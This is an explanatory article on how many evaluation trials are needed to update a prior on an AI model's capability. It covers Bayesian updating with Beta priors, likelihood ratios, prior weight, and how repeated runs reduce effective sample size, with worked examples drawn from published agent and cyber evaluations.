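# How many evaluation trials are needed to update a prior on AI model capability

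## What a trial, a capability estimate and a prior are

AI developers, government institutes and independent testers measure what a model can do by setting it tasks and counting how many it solves. They call this an evaluation. Hard tasks are expensive to run because one attempt can use tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so evaluators often have only five or ten attempts at a task when they would like hundreds. Earlier models, trends and forecasts usually give them some idea of how a new model will do, and they have to decide how far a small set of results should change that idea.

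Suppose an evaluator thinks that a new model solves about 10% of a class of hard tasks. The evaluator picks ten of these tasks at random and gives the model one attempt at each. The model solves three. Should the evaluator's estimate now be 10%, 30% or something in between? Would another ten tasks be enough to answer that, or would it take another thousand?

### Items, trials and runs

Each of the ten tasks is an *item*, and each scored attempt at an item is a *trial*. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses both words this way. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" in the same sense but calls an item a "task". A *run* is one pass through all the items of an evaluation. The example therefore has ten items, ten trials and one run, and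 a second run would add ten trials but no new items.

Published results do not always follow this usage. "Run" is the least consistent term, since some evaluators use it for a single attempt and others for a whole programme of tests. Readers who see "3 of 10" in a report therefore have to check what the ten were. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking which terms the field should standardise, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

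In April 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. These ten trials on one item give a rough idea of how reliably the model gets through that network, but much less of an idea of how it would do on others. The same model never finished the attack on a second simulated network, which had industrial control systems.

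### Why the same model passes and fails the same item

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model draws one of them. The draws can differ each time the same request is repeated. In a short answer this may change only the wording, but in a long task a small early difference can lead the model to take very different steps later.

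Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps. They ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, on average. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so it had both passes and failures on more than a third of the tasks.

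A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even when evaluators set its "temperature" to zero, so that it always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. A different order changes the rounding slightly, which occasionally changes which token is most probable. When the company rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. Evaluators who test a model over an ordinary commercial connection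 usually can't control this order.

A model's score on a single item can vary greatly between attempts. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on workplace software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the testers reset the software to the same state before every attempt. A single failure can also come from an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misreads the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats one failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", and the same caution applies to a single success.

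### Capability, and the conditions it depends on

Because outcomes vary, it makes sense to define a *capability* as the probability that a model succeeds on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. In the example, it is the model's chance of solving a task picked at random from the class. The evaluator estimated this chance at 10% before the test, and the model's 30% score is another estimate of it.

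A success rate is more useful than the everyday description of a model as able or unable to do something, because what the rate means in practice depends on who is using the model. If a model solves an item in one attempt out of ten, someone who can try ten times and can tell when an attempt has worked has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who needs the right result first time has a 10% chance.

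The same overall rate can also come from very different patterns. A model with a capability of 10% might always solve one task in ten and never solve the rest, or it might solve every task one time in ten. NIST's *New Report* describes statistical models that separate variation between tasks from variation within the same task. With one trial per task, as in the example, the evaluator can't tell which pattern is the true one.

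The words "under stated conditions" matter at least as much as the rate. The clearest evidence concerns the token budget, the amount of text a model may process before the evaluator stops it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the UK institute tested could finish the 32-step network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens. The 3 successes in 10 came with a budget of 100 million. If the testers had stopped every attempt at 10 million, they would very likely have recorded 0 of 10 for the same model. For another recent model, AISI estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. The estimate rose from around 40 minutes on a budget of 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours on 50 million.

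An agent's score belongs to the model together with the software that gives it tools and instructions. Besides the budget, the score can change with the prompt, the company that hosts the model, whether its safeguards are on, and the exact version of the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With ten trials of each version, chance could account for a good part of the difference between 3 and 6 successes. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't simply pool the results into 9 of 20, because they come from two versions of the model.

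An evaluator can combine a prior expectation with a test result only if both concern the same conditions. Suppose the evaluator's 10% came from tests of earlier models with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the new model had 50 million. The three successes then reflect both a new model and a larger budget, and the evaluator can't tell from them alone how much each contributed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and recommends comparing generations of models at matched budgets for this reason. The evaluator could rerun an earlier model at 50 million tokens. If that costs too much, the evaluator could instead work out what the old results imply for the larger budget and place less confidence in the new expectation.

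### Prior and posterior

A *prior* is the probability distribution that an evaluator holds over the possible values of the capability before seeing the trials. It includes how sure the evaluator is, which an estimate of "about 10%" leaves out. Two evaluators might both give that estimate with different degrees of confidence. The first is nearly sure that the capability lies between 8% and 12%, because a very similar model has already been through hundreds of trials. The second would not be very surprised by 2% or 40%. The *posterior* is the distribution after the evaluator has taken the trials into account. Three successes in ten trials should barely shift the first evaluator's distribution but should shift the second's a good deal.

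*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which sets out a Bayesian method for scoring language models, allows either a uniform prior, in which every success rate is equally likely, or one based on earlier evidence about the model. A uniform prior is an odd choice for a class of hard tasks, because it makes a success rate above 90% exactly as likely as one below 10%. Priors can also be based on trends, but trends can break. The UK's AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. In May 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed that trend, and that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. A prior that closely followed the old trend would have been too low and too confident.

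The evaluator should write down the prior, whatever its source, before the test, because someone who has already seen three successes will find it hard to remember how surprising they would have seemed beforehand.

### Bayesian and frequentist reasoning

Statisticians have two main ways of learning from such results. The Bayesian approach uses the prior directly. The evaluator starts with degrees of belief about the possible values of the capability, and each result shifts belief towards the values that made that result more likely. For example, a model that solves 30% of the tasks produces 3 successes in 10 more often than a model that solves 10%, so that result strengthens belief in 30% relative to 10%. The updated beliefs form the posterior, which gives the probability that the capability exceeds any chosen level, such as 20%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*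 (2025) also uses the approach to guide testing, with a procedure that chooses the next prompt based on the results so far and needs fewer samples than spreading them evenly across prompts. The weakness of the approach is that two evaluators with different priors will reach different posteriors from the same data, so each has to be able to defend their prior.

The frequentist approach leaves the prior out of the calculation. It treats the capability as a fixed number and uses probability only to describe how results would vary if somebody repeated the test many times. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) takes this view. It treats the items as coming from an unseen "question universe" and the observed score as an estimate, with a margin of error, of the average over that universe. In the example, a frequentist might ask how often a model with a true rate of 10%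 would solve three or more of ten tasks. This would happen about 7% of the time, which is unusual but not extremely rare. The 7% is *not* the probability that the capability is 10%, which would require a prior to calculate. The textbook chapter *Likelihoods* explains that one branch of the approach, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is more about how to act than what to believe. The tester fixes a decision rule in advance and controls how often it will lead to each kind of error. Frequentist results are easier to compare across evaluators who disagree about priors, but an evaluator with good reasons to expect 10% has no direct way to include those reasons in the calculation.

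### Three questions about the number of trials

"How many trials are needed to update a prior?" combines three questions: when belief should change at all, when the data should count for more than the prior, and when a decision should change. The statistician Richard Royall similarly distinguished what the data are evidence for from what to believe and how to act. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) summarises and criticises his views.

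An evaluator should update their estimate of a model's capability after the first informative trial. A trial is informative if its outcome was more likely under some of the capabilities the evaluator considers possible than under others. In the example, the first task is already informative. A failure would lower the estimate slightly, because the evaluator expected one nine times out of ten, while a success would raise it by much more. Some trials carry no information, such as those on a task so badly specified that no model could pass it. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many trials on a task, the task is more often broken than too hard for the model. Apart from such cases, no sample is too small to affect the estimate, though having only ten trials is a reason to change it less.

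Whether the data should outweigh the prior depends on how much evidence supports the prior and how informative the trials are. If the 10% prior is a guess from one loosely similar model, a handful of new trials can outweigh it. If it rests on hundreds of trials of a nearly identical model, the evaluator will need a comparable number to outweigh it. Ten attempts at one item usually provide less information about a class of tasks than single attempts at ten items, and a success is weak evidence of capability if the model saw the answer in training.

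Whether trial results should change a decision also depends on how much harm an error would do. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half of these tasks, three successes in ten raise the evaluator's estimate, perhaps a lot, but probably don't change the right decision. If the promise takes effect at 20%, the same ten trials put the decision in doubt, and more trials may be worth paying for. If missing a dangerous capability would do far more harm than a needless precaution, the developer might reasonably act straight away, even while the prior still counts for more than the data. In ordinary product development, the stakes are lower and the differences are often larger. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks a good start there, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects big enough to show up in a small sample. A team that wants to detect a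 small improvement in a mature agent may need many more.

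## How far each result should move a prior

If the evaluator's ten trials are independent and the scoring program marks every attempt correctly, the evaluator can calculate exactly how far each result should move the prior. Independence here means that, for a model with a given capability, the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the outcome of the next. Real evaluations often break both assumptions.

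### Comparing two possible rates

The arithmetic is easiest if the evaluator considers only two possibilities: the model solves either 10% or 30% of the tasks. Before the test, the evaluator gives the higher rate one chance in ten. The *odds* on the higher rate, meaning its probability divided by that of the lower rate, are then 1 to 9.

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. A success has a probability of 30% under the higher rate and 10% under the lower, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A failure has probabilities of 70% and 90%, so its ratio is 0.78, and one success slightly outweighs four failures.

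If the model solves the first task, the odds on the higher rate go from 1:9 to 3:9, and its probability rises from 10% to 25%. If the model fails, the probability drops only to 8%. When trials are independent, the evaluator multiplies the odds by 3 for each success and by 7/9 for each failure, in any order. Three successes and seven failures give 3³ × (7/9)⁷, or about 4.6, which turns odds of 1:9 into a probability of 34%. The evaluator should still consider the 10% rate more likely, even though the model scored exactly 30%. At the same success rate, 6 successes in 20 trials raise the probability to 71%, and 9 in 30 raise it to 92%.

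### Planning the number of trials

An evaluator can turn this around and ask, before testing, how many trials it will take to reach a given level of confidence. Logarithms help because they turn the multiplication into addition. Each success adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the logarithm of the odds, and each failure takes away 0.25. If the true rate is 30%, the average gain per trial is

D = 0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(7/9) ≈ 0.154.

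Statisticians call D the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two hypotheses. The number of trials needed is roughly the total distance divided by the average step:

n ≈ ln(target odds / prior odds) / D.

To go from 1:9 to 9:1, the odds have to grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so this takes about 29 trials if the higher rate is true.

That figure is an average, and luck matters a lot with so few trials. A model with a true rate of 30% has only a 52% chance of solving at least nine of 29 tasks, the number needed to bring the odds to 9:1. About a third of the time it will solve seven or fewer, and the evaluator will still think the lower rate is at least slightly more likely. An 80% chance of reaching 9:1 requires about 55 trials.

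D also depends on which hypothesis is true. If the true rate is 10%, the average gain per trial in favour of 10% is only 0.116, because most results are failures and each failure shifts the odds only slightly. Starting from even odds, the evaluator would need about 14 trials to reach 9:1 in favour of 30% if that is the true rate, but about 19 to reach 9:1 in favour of 10% if the true rate is 10%.

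Scepticism turns out to be fairly cheap to overcome. An evaluator who starts at 1:99 instead of 1:9 needs about 44 trials to reach 9:1, and one who starts at 1:999 needs about 59. Every tenfold increase in initial doubt costs the same 15 trials, because the formula contains only the logarithm of the prior odds. The gap between the two rates matters far more:

| Rate compared with 10% | Average gain per trial (D) | Trials to go from 1:9 to 9:1 if the higher rate is true |
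| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.511 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.154 | 29 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 99 |
| 15% | 0.012 | 360 |
| 12% | 0.0021 | 2,100 |

When the two rates are close, D is roughly the squared gap between them divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is either rate, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Ten trials can usually separate a model that solves 50% of tasks from one that solves 10%, but they are nearly useless for telling 12% from 10%.

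The two-rate calculation can mislead if the true rate is 20%. Successes and failures then almost cancel out, so the odds rise and fall by luck, and a long enough series of trials can leave the evaluator very confident in a wrong rate, either 30% or 10%.

### Spreading belief over every rate

To avoid this, the evaluator can spread the prior over every rate from 0 to 100%, usually with a *Beta distribution*. This distribution has two parameters, a and b, and gives each rate p a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The probability of getting s successes and n − s failures in a particular order is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with s added to a and n − s added to b. The testing procedure in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* makes this update separately for each prompt, after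 every new trial.

The mean of the distribution is a/(a + b), and a + b is the *prior weight*, the number of trials that the prior counts for. A Beta(2,18) prior has a mean of 10% and a weight of 20 trials. It puts 95% of its probability between about 1% and 26%, which seems a reasonable way to express "about 10%, but I'm not sure". Three successes in ten trials turn it into Beta(5,25), with a mean of 16.7%, and the probability that the capability exceeds 20% rises from 8% to 28%. Thirty successes in 100 would turn it into Beta(32,88), with a mean of 26.7%.

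The same update shows how prior and data share the result. Write w for the prior weight. The posterior mean is (a + s)/(w + n). Since a is w times the prior mean and s is n times the observed rate, this equals

w/(n + w) × prior mean + n/(n + w) × observed rate.

With n trials and a prior weight of w, the data's share of the updated estimate is n/(n + w). If the prior weight is 20, ten trials have a share of one third, so the estimate moves a third of the way from the prior's 10% to the observed 30%. A hundred trials have a share of five sixths. The prior and the data count equally when n = w, which is 20 trials here, and the data's share reaches nine tenths at 180 trials.

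Everything then depends on the prior weight. Take the two evaluators who both expected about 10% but with very different confidence. The one who was nearly sure that the rate lay between 8% and 12% has a prior worth about 860 trials. The one who wouldn't have been very surprised by 2% or 40% has a prior worth about five. Here is where different weights leave the estimate when the model succeeds 30% of the time:

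| Prior weight (mean 10%) | After 3 of 10 | After 30 of 100 | After 300 of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 23.3% | 29.0% | 29.9% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 100 | 11.8% | 20.0% | 28.2% |
| 860 | 10.2% | 12.1% | 20.8% |

The shape of a prior also affects how far a result moves it. After 3 successes in 10 trials, the two-rate calculation gives an average estimate of 16.8%, almost the same as the Beta(2,18) prior. After 9 in 30, it gives 28.4%, against 22% for the Beta prior. The two-rate prior allows no rates between its two values, so belief shifts almost entirely to the higher one once the lower looks unlikely.

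Some evaluators prefer to start from Beta(1,1), the uniform prior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends it as a simple method for small evaluations. In the paper's simulations of tests with 3 to 100 trials, the intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. However, the true rates in the main experiment were drawn from the same uniform distribution, so the prior was correct by design. A uniform prior carries the weight of only two trials, but its mean is 50%. After 3 successes in 10 trials, it gives an estimate of 33%, which is higher than both the score and the evaluator's expectation. *Six Maxims of Statistical Acumen for Astronomical Data Analysis* (2024) warns that all priors are informative, including uniform ones.

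### When the exact prior stops mattering

After 1,000 trials, evaluators with prior weights of 5, 20 and 100 would give estimates within two percentage points of each other. The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage described the general rule in 1963 and called it the *principle of stable estimation*. When the data are precise enough, people who start with a wide range of priors reach practically the same conclusion, and each can calculate as though their prior had been flat.

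Savage (1962) had illustrated the idea in a lecture with the example of weighing a potato. Someone holding a potato may have only a vague idea of its weight, but probably finds 146 grams about as likely as 147. Their prior might vary by a few percent at most within any 10-gram stretch between 100 and 300 grams, and it is not enormously higher anywhere outside that range. They put the potato on a balance with a standard error of 1 gram, and it reads 174.3 grams. The reading all but rules out weights more than 5 grams away, and the prior is nearly flat within those 5 grams. The posterior is therefore very close to a normal distribution around 174.3 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram, whatever the details of the prior.

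This requires a prior that is nearly constant over the values that fit the data and not vastly higher anywhere else. Savage described how each condition can fail when you weigh a potato. If you weighed one yesterday and think this may be the same one, your prior has a sharp peak at yesterday's weight. The first condition fails if that peak is close to the new reading, and the second fails if it is 4 or 5 grams away and you are almost certain that the potato is the same. An evaluator has a similarly peaked prior when a developer submits a lightly modified version of a model that has already been through hundreds of trials.

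With a Beta(2,18) prior and an observed success rate of 30%, ten trials have a standard error of about 14 points, which is far too imprecise to meet the conditions for ignoring the prior. A hundred trials have a standard error of 4.6 points, so rates from roughly 21% to 39% remain plausible. The prior's density falls by a factor of more than 40 over that range, so it is far from flat. With 1,000 trials the range narrows to 27–33%, and the density still falls by a factor of three, but the prior moves the estimate by only 0.4 points, from 30% to 29.6%. The conditions are therefore stricter than most evaluators need. An evaluator who can tolerate an error of half a point can ignore this prior after about 1,000 trials, but not after ten or 100.

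*Overcoming priors anxiety* (1999) similarly limits its defense of a uniform prior on a proportion to routine measurements where the normal approximation roughly holds. An expensive evaluation with five or ten attempts doesn't meet that condition.

Data may not outweigh the prior. Hill (1989), in *A Theory of Bayesian Data Analysis*, imagines walking through a northern city on a December day that feels like 60 degrees Fahrenheit and passing a bank thermometer that reads 25. The thermometer is usually accurate to within a few degrees, yet Hill thinks most people would trust their own judgement over it. Whether to believe the prior or the reading depends on how sharp the prior is compared with the distribution of possible errors. Similarly, an evaluator who gets a very surprising score has to consider whether the test is broken.

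Statisticians have also proved theorems about what happens as data become more plentiful or precise. *Locally uniform prior distributions* (Hartigan, 1996) identifies exactly which priors stop affecting the result as measurement error shrinks to zero. A prior density that is positive and continuous at the true value is sufficient, and some discrete priors also qualify. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) describes a familiar defence of subjective priors, which is that under suitable conditions, people whose opinions aren't extreme will almost surely converge on the truth as they share more evidence. These theorems are reassuring about the long run, but an evaluator with ten trials can't use them to calculate how far to move a prior.

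Some statisticians think the whole defence is weak. A. W. F. Edwards (not the Edwards who helped formulate the principle) wrote, "The less said about this 'defence' the better." Owhadi and Scovel (2015) quote him in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* and add a mathematical objection. Under general conditions, if people specify only a limited number of a prior's features, almost any conclusion will follow from some prior with those features, however much data there is.

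For example, suppose an evaluator specifies only that the prior mean is 10%. One prior that fits puts nearly 90% of its probability on a success rate of 0%, nearly 10% on a rate of 100%, and the tiny remainder on a rate of 60%. One success and one failure rule out both extremes, so the evaluator must then be certain that the rate is 60%, and would remain certain even after seeing 300 successes in 1,000 trials.

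No sensible evaluator holds such a prior. In reply, the statistician Christian Hennig similarly asked why anyone would want a prior that excludes values they can't rule out. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that the conclusions are robust if the unknown quantity has a bounded range, the model of the data is correct, and the prior puts some probability near every possible value. A success rate has a bounded range, and every Beta prior covers all of it. But they also argued that when the model of the data is wrong, even a smooth prior doesn't make the conclusions robust. That is probably the more serious worry for AI evaluations, where trials may not be independent and scores may be wrong.

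### Priors of exactly zero

Enough evidence can overcome any doubt short of certainty. But if the prior odds are zero, the posterior odds are also zero, whatever the likelihood ratio. *Cromwell's rule* is the advice never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

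*Musicians, Drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (Cook, 2008) compares a musician who claims to identify composers with a drunk who claims to predict coin tosses. Both are right ten times out of ten. Most people would believe the musician and still doubt the drunk, but both claims should have gained credibility. Someone who gave the drunk one chance in a million of being infallible should now give about one in 1,000, since ten correct guesses are 1,024 times more probable from an infallible predictor than from a lucky one. After twenty correct guesses the probability would be about 51%, though someone who started at zero would still be at zero.

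Evaluators can easily assign zero prior probability to a possible success rate by accident. Suppose no earlier model has solved more than 20% of the tasks, and the evaluator chooses a prior that is uniform between 0 and 20%. If the new model's true rate is 30%, the posterior will concentrate just below 20% and narrow with every batch of trials, so the evaluator will become more and more sure of a wrong answer. *Six Maxims of Statistical Acumen for Astronomical Data Analysis* describes the same problem with a bounded prior on a time delay, which even a trillion observations couldn't overcome. The two-rate calculation also assigns zero probability to every rate except 10% and 30%. A simple precaution is to spread 1% of the prior probability over the whole range. The planning formula shows that evidence can overcome odds of 1:99 without a huge number of trials.

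### Putting a number on the prior weight

Evaluators often can't say how much weight their prior deserves, which all of this assumes they can. An evaluator may readily say "about 10%" but have no idea whether that opinion should count as much as five trials or 100. Savage accepted that people are often vague about their priors but denied that they know nothing. For example, someone who had to post a potato without weighing it could put on enough stamps to be fairly sure that it wouldn't come back, without paying several times too much.

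One way to find the weight is to imagine a result. Before the test, a colleague asks the evaluator, "If the model solved five of the ten tasks, what would your estimate be then?" Rearranging the formula for the posterior mean gives

w = n × (imagined rate − revised estimate) / (revised estimate − original estimate).

If an evaluator expects a model to succeed 10% of the time and it then succeeds in 5 of 10 trials, the evaluator's revised estimate shows how much weight the prior carries. A revised estimate of 23% implies a prior weight of 10 × (50 − 23)/(23 − 10), or about 21 trials, while 40% implies about three.

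Before the real results arrive, the evaluator can check this against a 95% range for the rate. For a Beta distribution with mean m, the weight is m(1 − m) divided by the variance, minus one, and the standard deviation is very roughly a quarter of the width of the 95% range. An evaluator who is 95% sure that the rate lies between 1% and 26% has a standard deviation of about 6 points and a prior weight of about 22, which fits the first answer well. Someone who gives a range of 8% to 12% but would raise their estimate to 23% after five successes either has stated too narrow a range or has a prior that no single Beta distribution can describe.

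*Overcoming priors anxiety* suggests another check, which is to calculate the answer from a uniform prior and compare it with the answer you were ready to accept. If a uniform prior turns 3 successes in 10 trials into an estimate of 33%, and an evaluator thinks this is much too high, the evaluator evidently knows something that the uniform prior leaves out.

Priors that are supposed to contain no information disagree when data are scarce, so evaluators can't avoid the problem by choosing one. After 0 successes in 10 trials, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 8.3%, while Beta(½,½), another standard choice, gives 4.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites this disagreement as a reason to state what one actually believes, on the grounds that "it is better to be candid than conservative".

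An evaluator who still can't settle on one weight can try several. As Hill points out, if reasonable priors lead to different conclusions from the same data, that is important to know. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once the estimated capability reaches 20%. After 3 successes in 10 trials, a prior weight of 10 gives an estimate of exactly 20%, so the evaluator only has to decide whether the original 10% was worth more or less than ten trials. If the promise takes effect at 50%, the evaluator can leave the weight undecided, because no weight raises the estimate above 30%.

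## Repeated runs and new questions as independent evidence

An evaluator with a Beta(2,18) prior who sees 30 successes in 100 independent trials should raise their estimate from 10% to 26.7%. But suppose the 100 trials were ten runs of each of ten tasks, and the model passed three tasks on every run and failed the other seven on every run. The evaluator would still see 30 successes, but would know hardly any more about the class of tasks than after running each task once.

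### Variance between items and within them

Luck affects a score in two ways. The evaluator happens to pick some items and not others, and the model then happens to pass or fail on each attempt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two effects. Write x for the model's chance of success on a particular item. If the evaluator draws n items at random and gives the model one trial on each, the variance of the score is

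(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]) / n.

The first part, Var(x), measures how much the chance of success differs between items. The second part is the average randomness within an item. It is largest on items that the model solves half the time, and it is zero on items that the model always or never solves. If the evaluator runs every item K times and averages the results, the variance becomes

(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K) / n.

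K divides only the second part of the variance, so repeated runs can't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of items. New items reduce both parts.

Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread uniformly, so x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the randomness within items is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Running every item twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and running it six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeated runs don't reduce the 1/12.

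Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness. On true-or-false questions answered with a single token, a model at temperature zero always gives its more probable answer, so every item with x above 0.5 becomes a certain pass and every other item a certain failure. This removes the variance within items but, if x is uniform between 0 and 1, triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one ordinary trial per item, and rerunning the items no longer reduces it. The average can also shift. If x is instead uniform between 1/3 and 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. For questions like these, Miller recommends scoring each item by the probability the model gives to the correct token, which removes the randomness within items without changing how the model behaves.

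### Effective sample size

Two trials on the same item tend to have the same result, because an easy item is easy both times. The correlation between them, which statisticians call the *intraclass correlation* and write as ρ, equals the share of the variance that lies between items:

ρ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]).

With uniformly spread difficulty, ρ is 1/12 divided by 1/4, or 1/3. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the dependent ones that the evaluator actually ran. For n items with K runs each, it is

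nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

Ten items with ten runs each therefore count as 100 / (1 + 9 × 1/3), or 25 independent trials. A hundred runs of each item would count as 29.4. As K grows, the formula approaches n/ρ, so no number of runs on these ten items can count as more than 30 independent trials.

If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, ρ is 1 and repeats add nothing. If it solves every task one time in ten, ρ is 0 and a repeat is worth as much as a new task. Real evaluations fall somewhere between, and how much 100 trials are worth depends heavily on how the evaluator divides them:

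| Items and runs | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 1/3 | If ρ = 0.74 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 items, 1 run | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 items, 2 runs | 91 | 75 | 57 |
| 20 items, 5 runs | 71 | 43 | 25 |
| 10 items, 10 runs | 53 | 25 | 13 |
| 1 item, 100 runs | 9.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

To update a prior on the class of tasks, the evaluator can use the effective sample size instead of the number of trials. This approximation gives a good idea of the size of the correction. If ρ is 1/3, 30 successes in 100 trials on ten tasks count as 7.5 successes in 25. With a prior weight of 20, the data's share of the estimate falls from 83% to 56%, and the estimate rises to 21.1% instead of 26.7%. The probability that the capability exceeds 20% is about 55%, compared with about 96% if the evaluator treats all 100 trials as independent. If a developer has promised extra safeguards at 20%, an evaluator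 who assumes independence would think the question of whether they are needed is settled when it is still open.

The same correction applies to the prior. The evaluator who was nearly sure that the rate lay between 8% and 12% had a prior equivalent to about 860 trials. If that confidence came from running an earlier model 86 times on each of ten tasks, and ρ was again 1/3, the prior is equivalent to only about 29 trials when applied to other tasks of the same kind. With the same ρ, AISI's ten attempts at one simulated company network would count as 2.5 trials for a prior on network attacks in general, and a thousand attempts at that network would still count as fewer than three.

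### How strongly repeats correlate in practice

The uniform spread is a convenient assumption, and measured correlations are often higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. At the median correlation, each model's 495 trials under one prompt count as about 125 independent trials. The first run supplied 99 of these, so the other 396 trials added about 26. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the lowest correlation.

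These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Repeats would probably be less alike at higher temperatures or with more problems of middling difficulty. Agents on long tasks also seem less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On the 26 hardest questions, the correlation between repeats was 0.30 for GPT-4o, which solved 6.6%, and 0.63 for GPT-5, which solved 44.2%.

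Even with the lower correlation, GPT-4o's 1,664 trials on those questions count as about 83 independent trials, and the first eight runs alone would have counted as 66. Mustahsan and colleagues show that an evaluator with a fixed number of trials should spread them over as many items as possible. But their confidence interval formula divides by the total number of trials, as though all were independent. This would make GPT-4o's interval about 4.5 times too narrow for a claim about other questions of the same kind.

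An evaluator can only measure ρ by running at least some items more than once. Two runs are enough for a rough estimate. If p is the overall success rate and d is the share of items that the model passes exactly once, then

ρ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)).

For example, a model that solves 30% of its trials and passes exactly one of two runs on 20% of the items has a ρ of about 0.52. Zhou and colleagues used pilots of two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the correlation on the other half, and their predictions were off by about 0.1 on average. An evaluator who gives each item a single trial doesn't need to know ρ, because the formula then gives n for any value of ρ. The ten trials on ten randomly chosen tasks in the original example therefore count as ten independent trials.

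New items cost money, which is the best argument for repeats. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per item that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget:

K = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new item / cost of a trial).

If a new item costs as much as 50 trials, the best number of runs per item is ten when ρ is 1/3 and about four when ρ is 0.74. Where items already exist, evaluators should normally use them all before repeating any. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The best plan was to use new questions first, then new wordings of the prompt once the questions ran out. This gave roughly half the error of asking each question three times.

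### Items that come in groups

Scores on different questions can also be correlated. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such benchmarks. The calculation adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it, and negative otherwise. These terms roughly cancel if results within groups are unrelated, while each group counts as a single question if all the results within it are identical.

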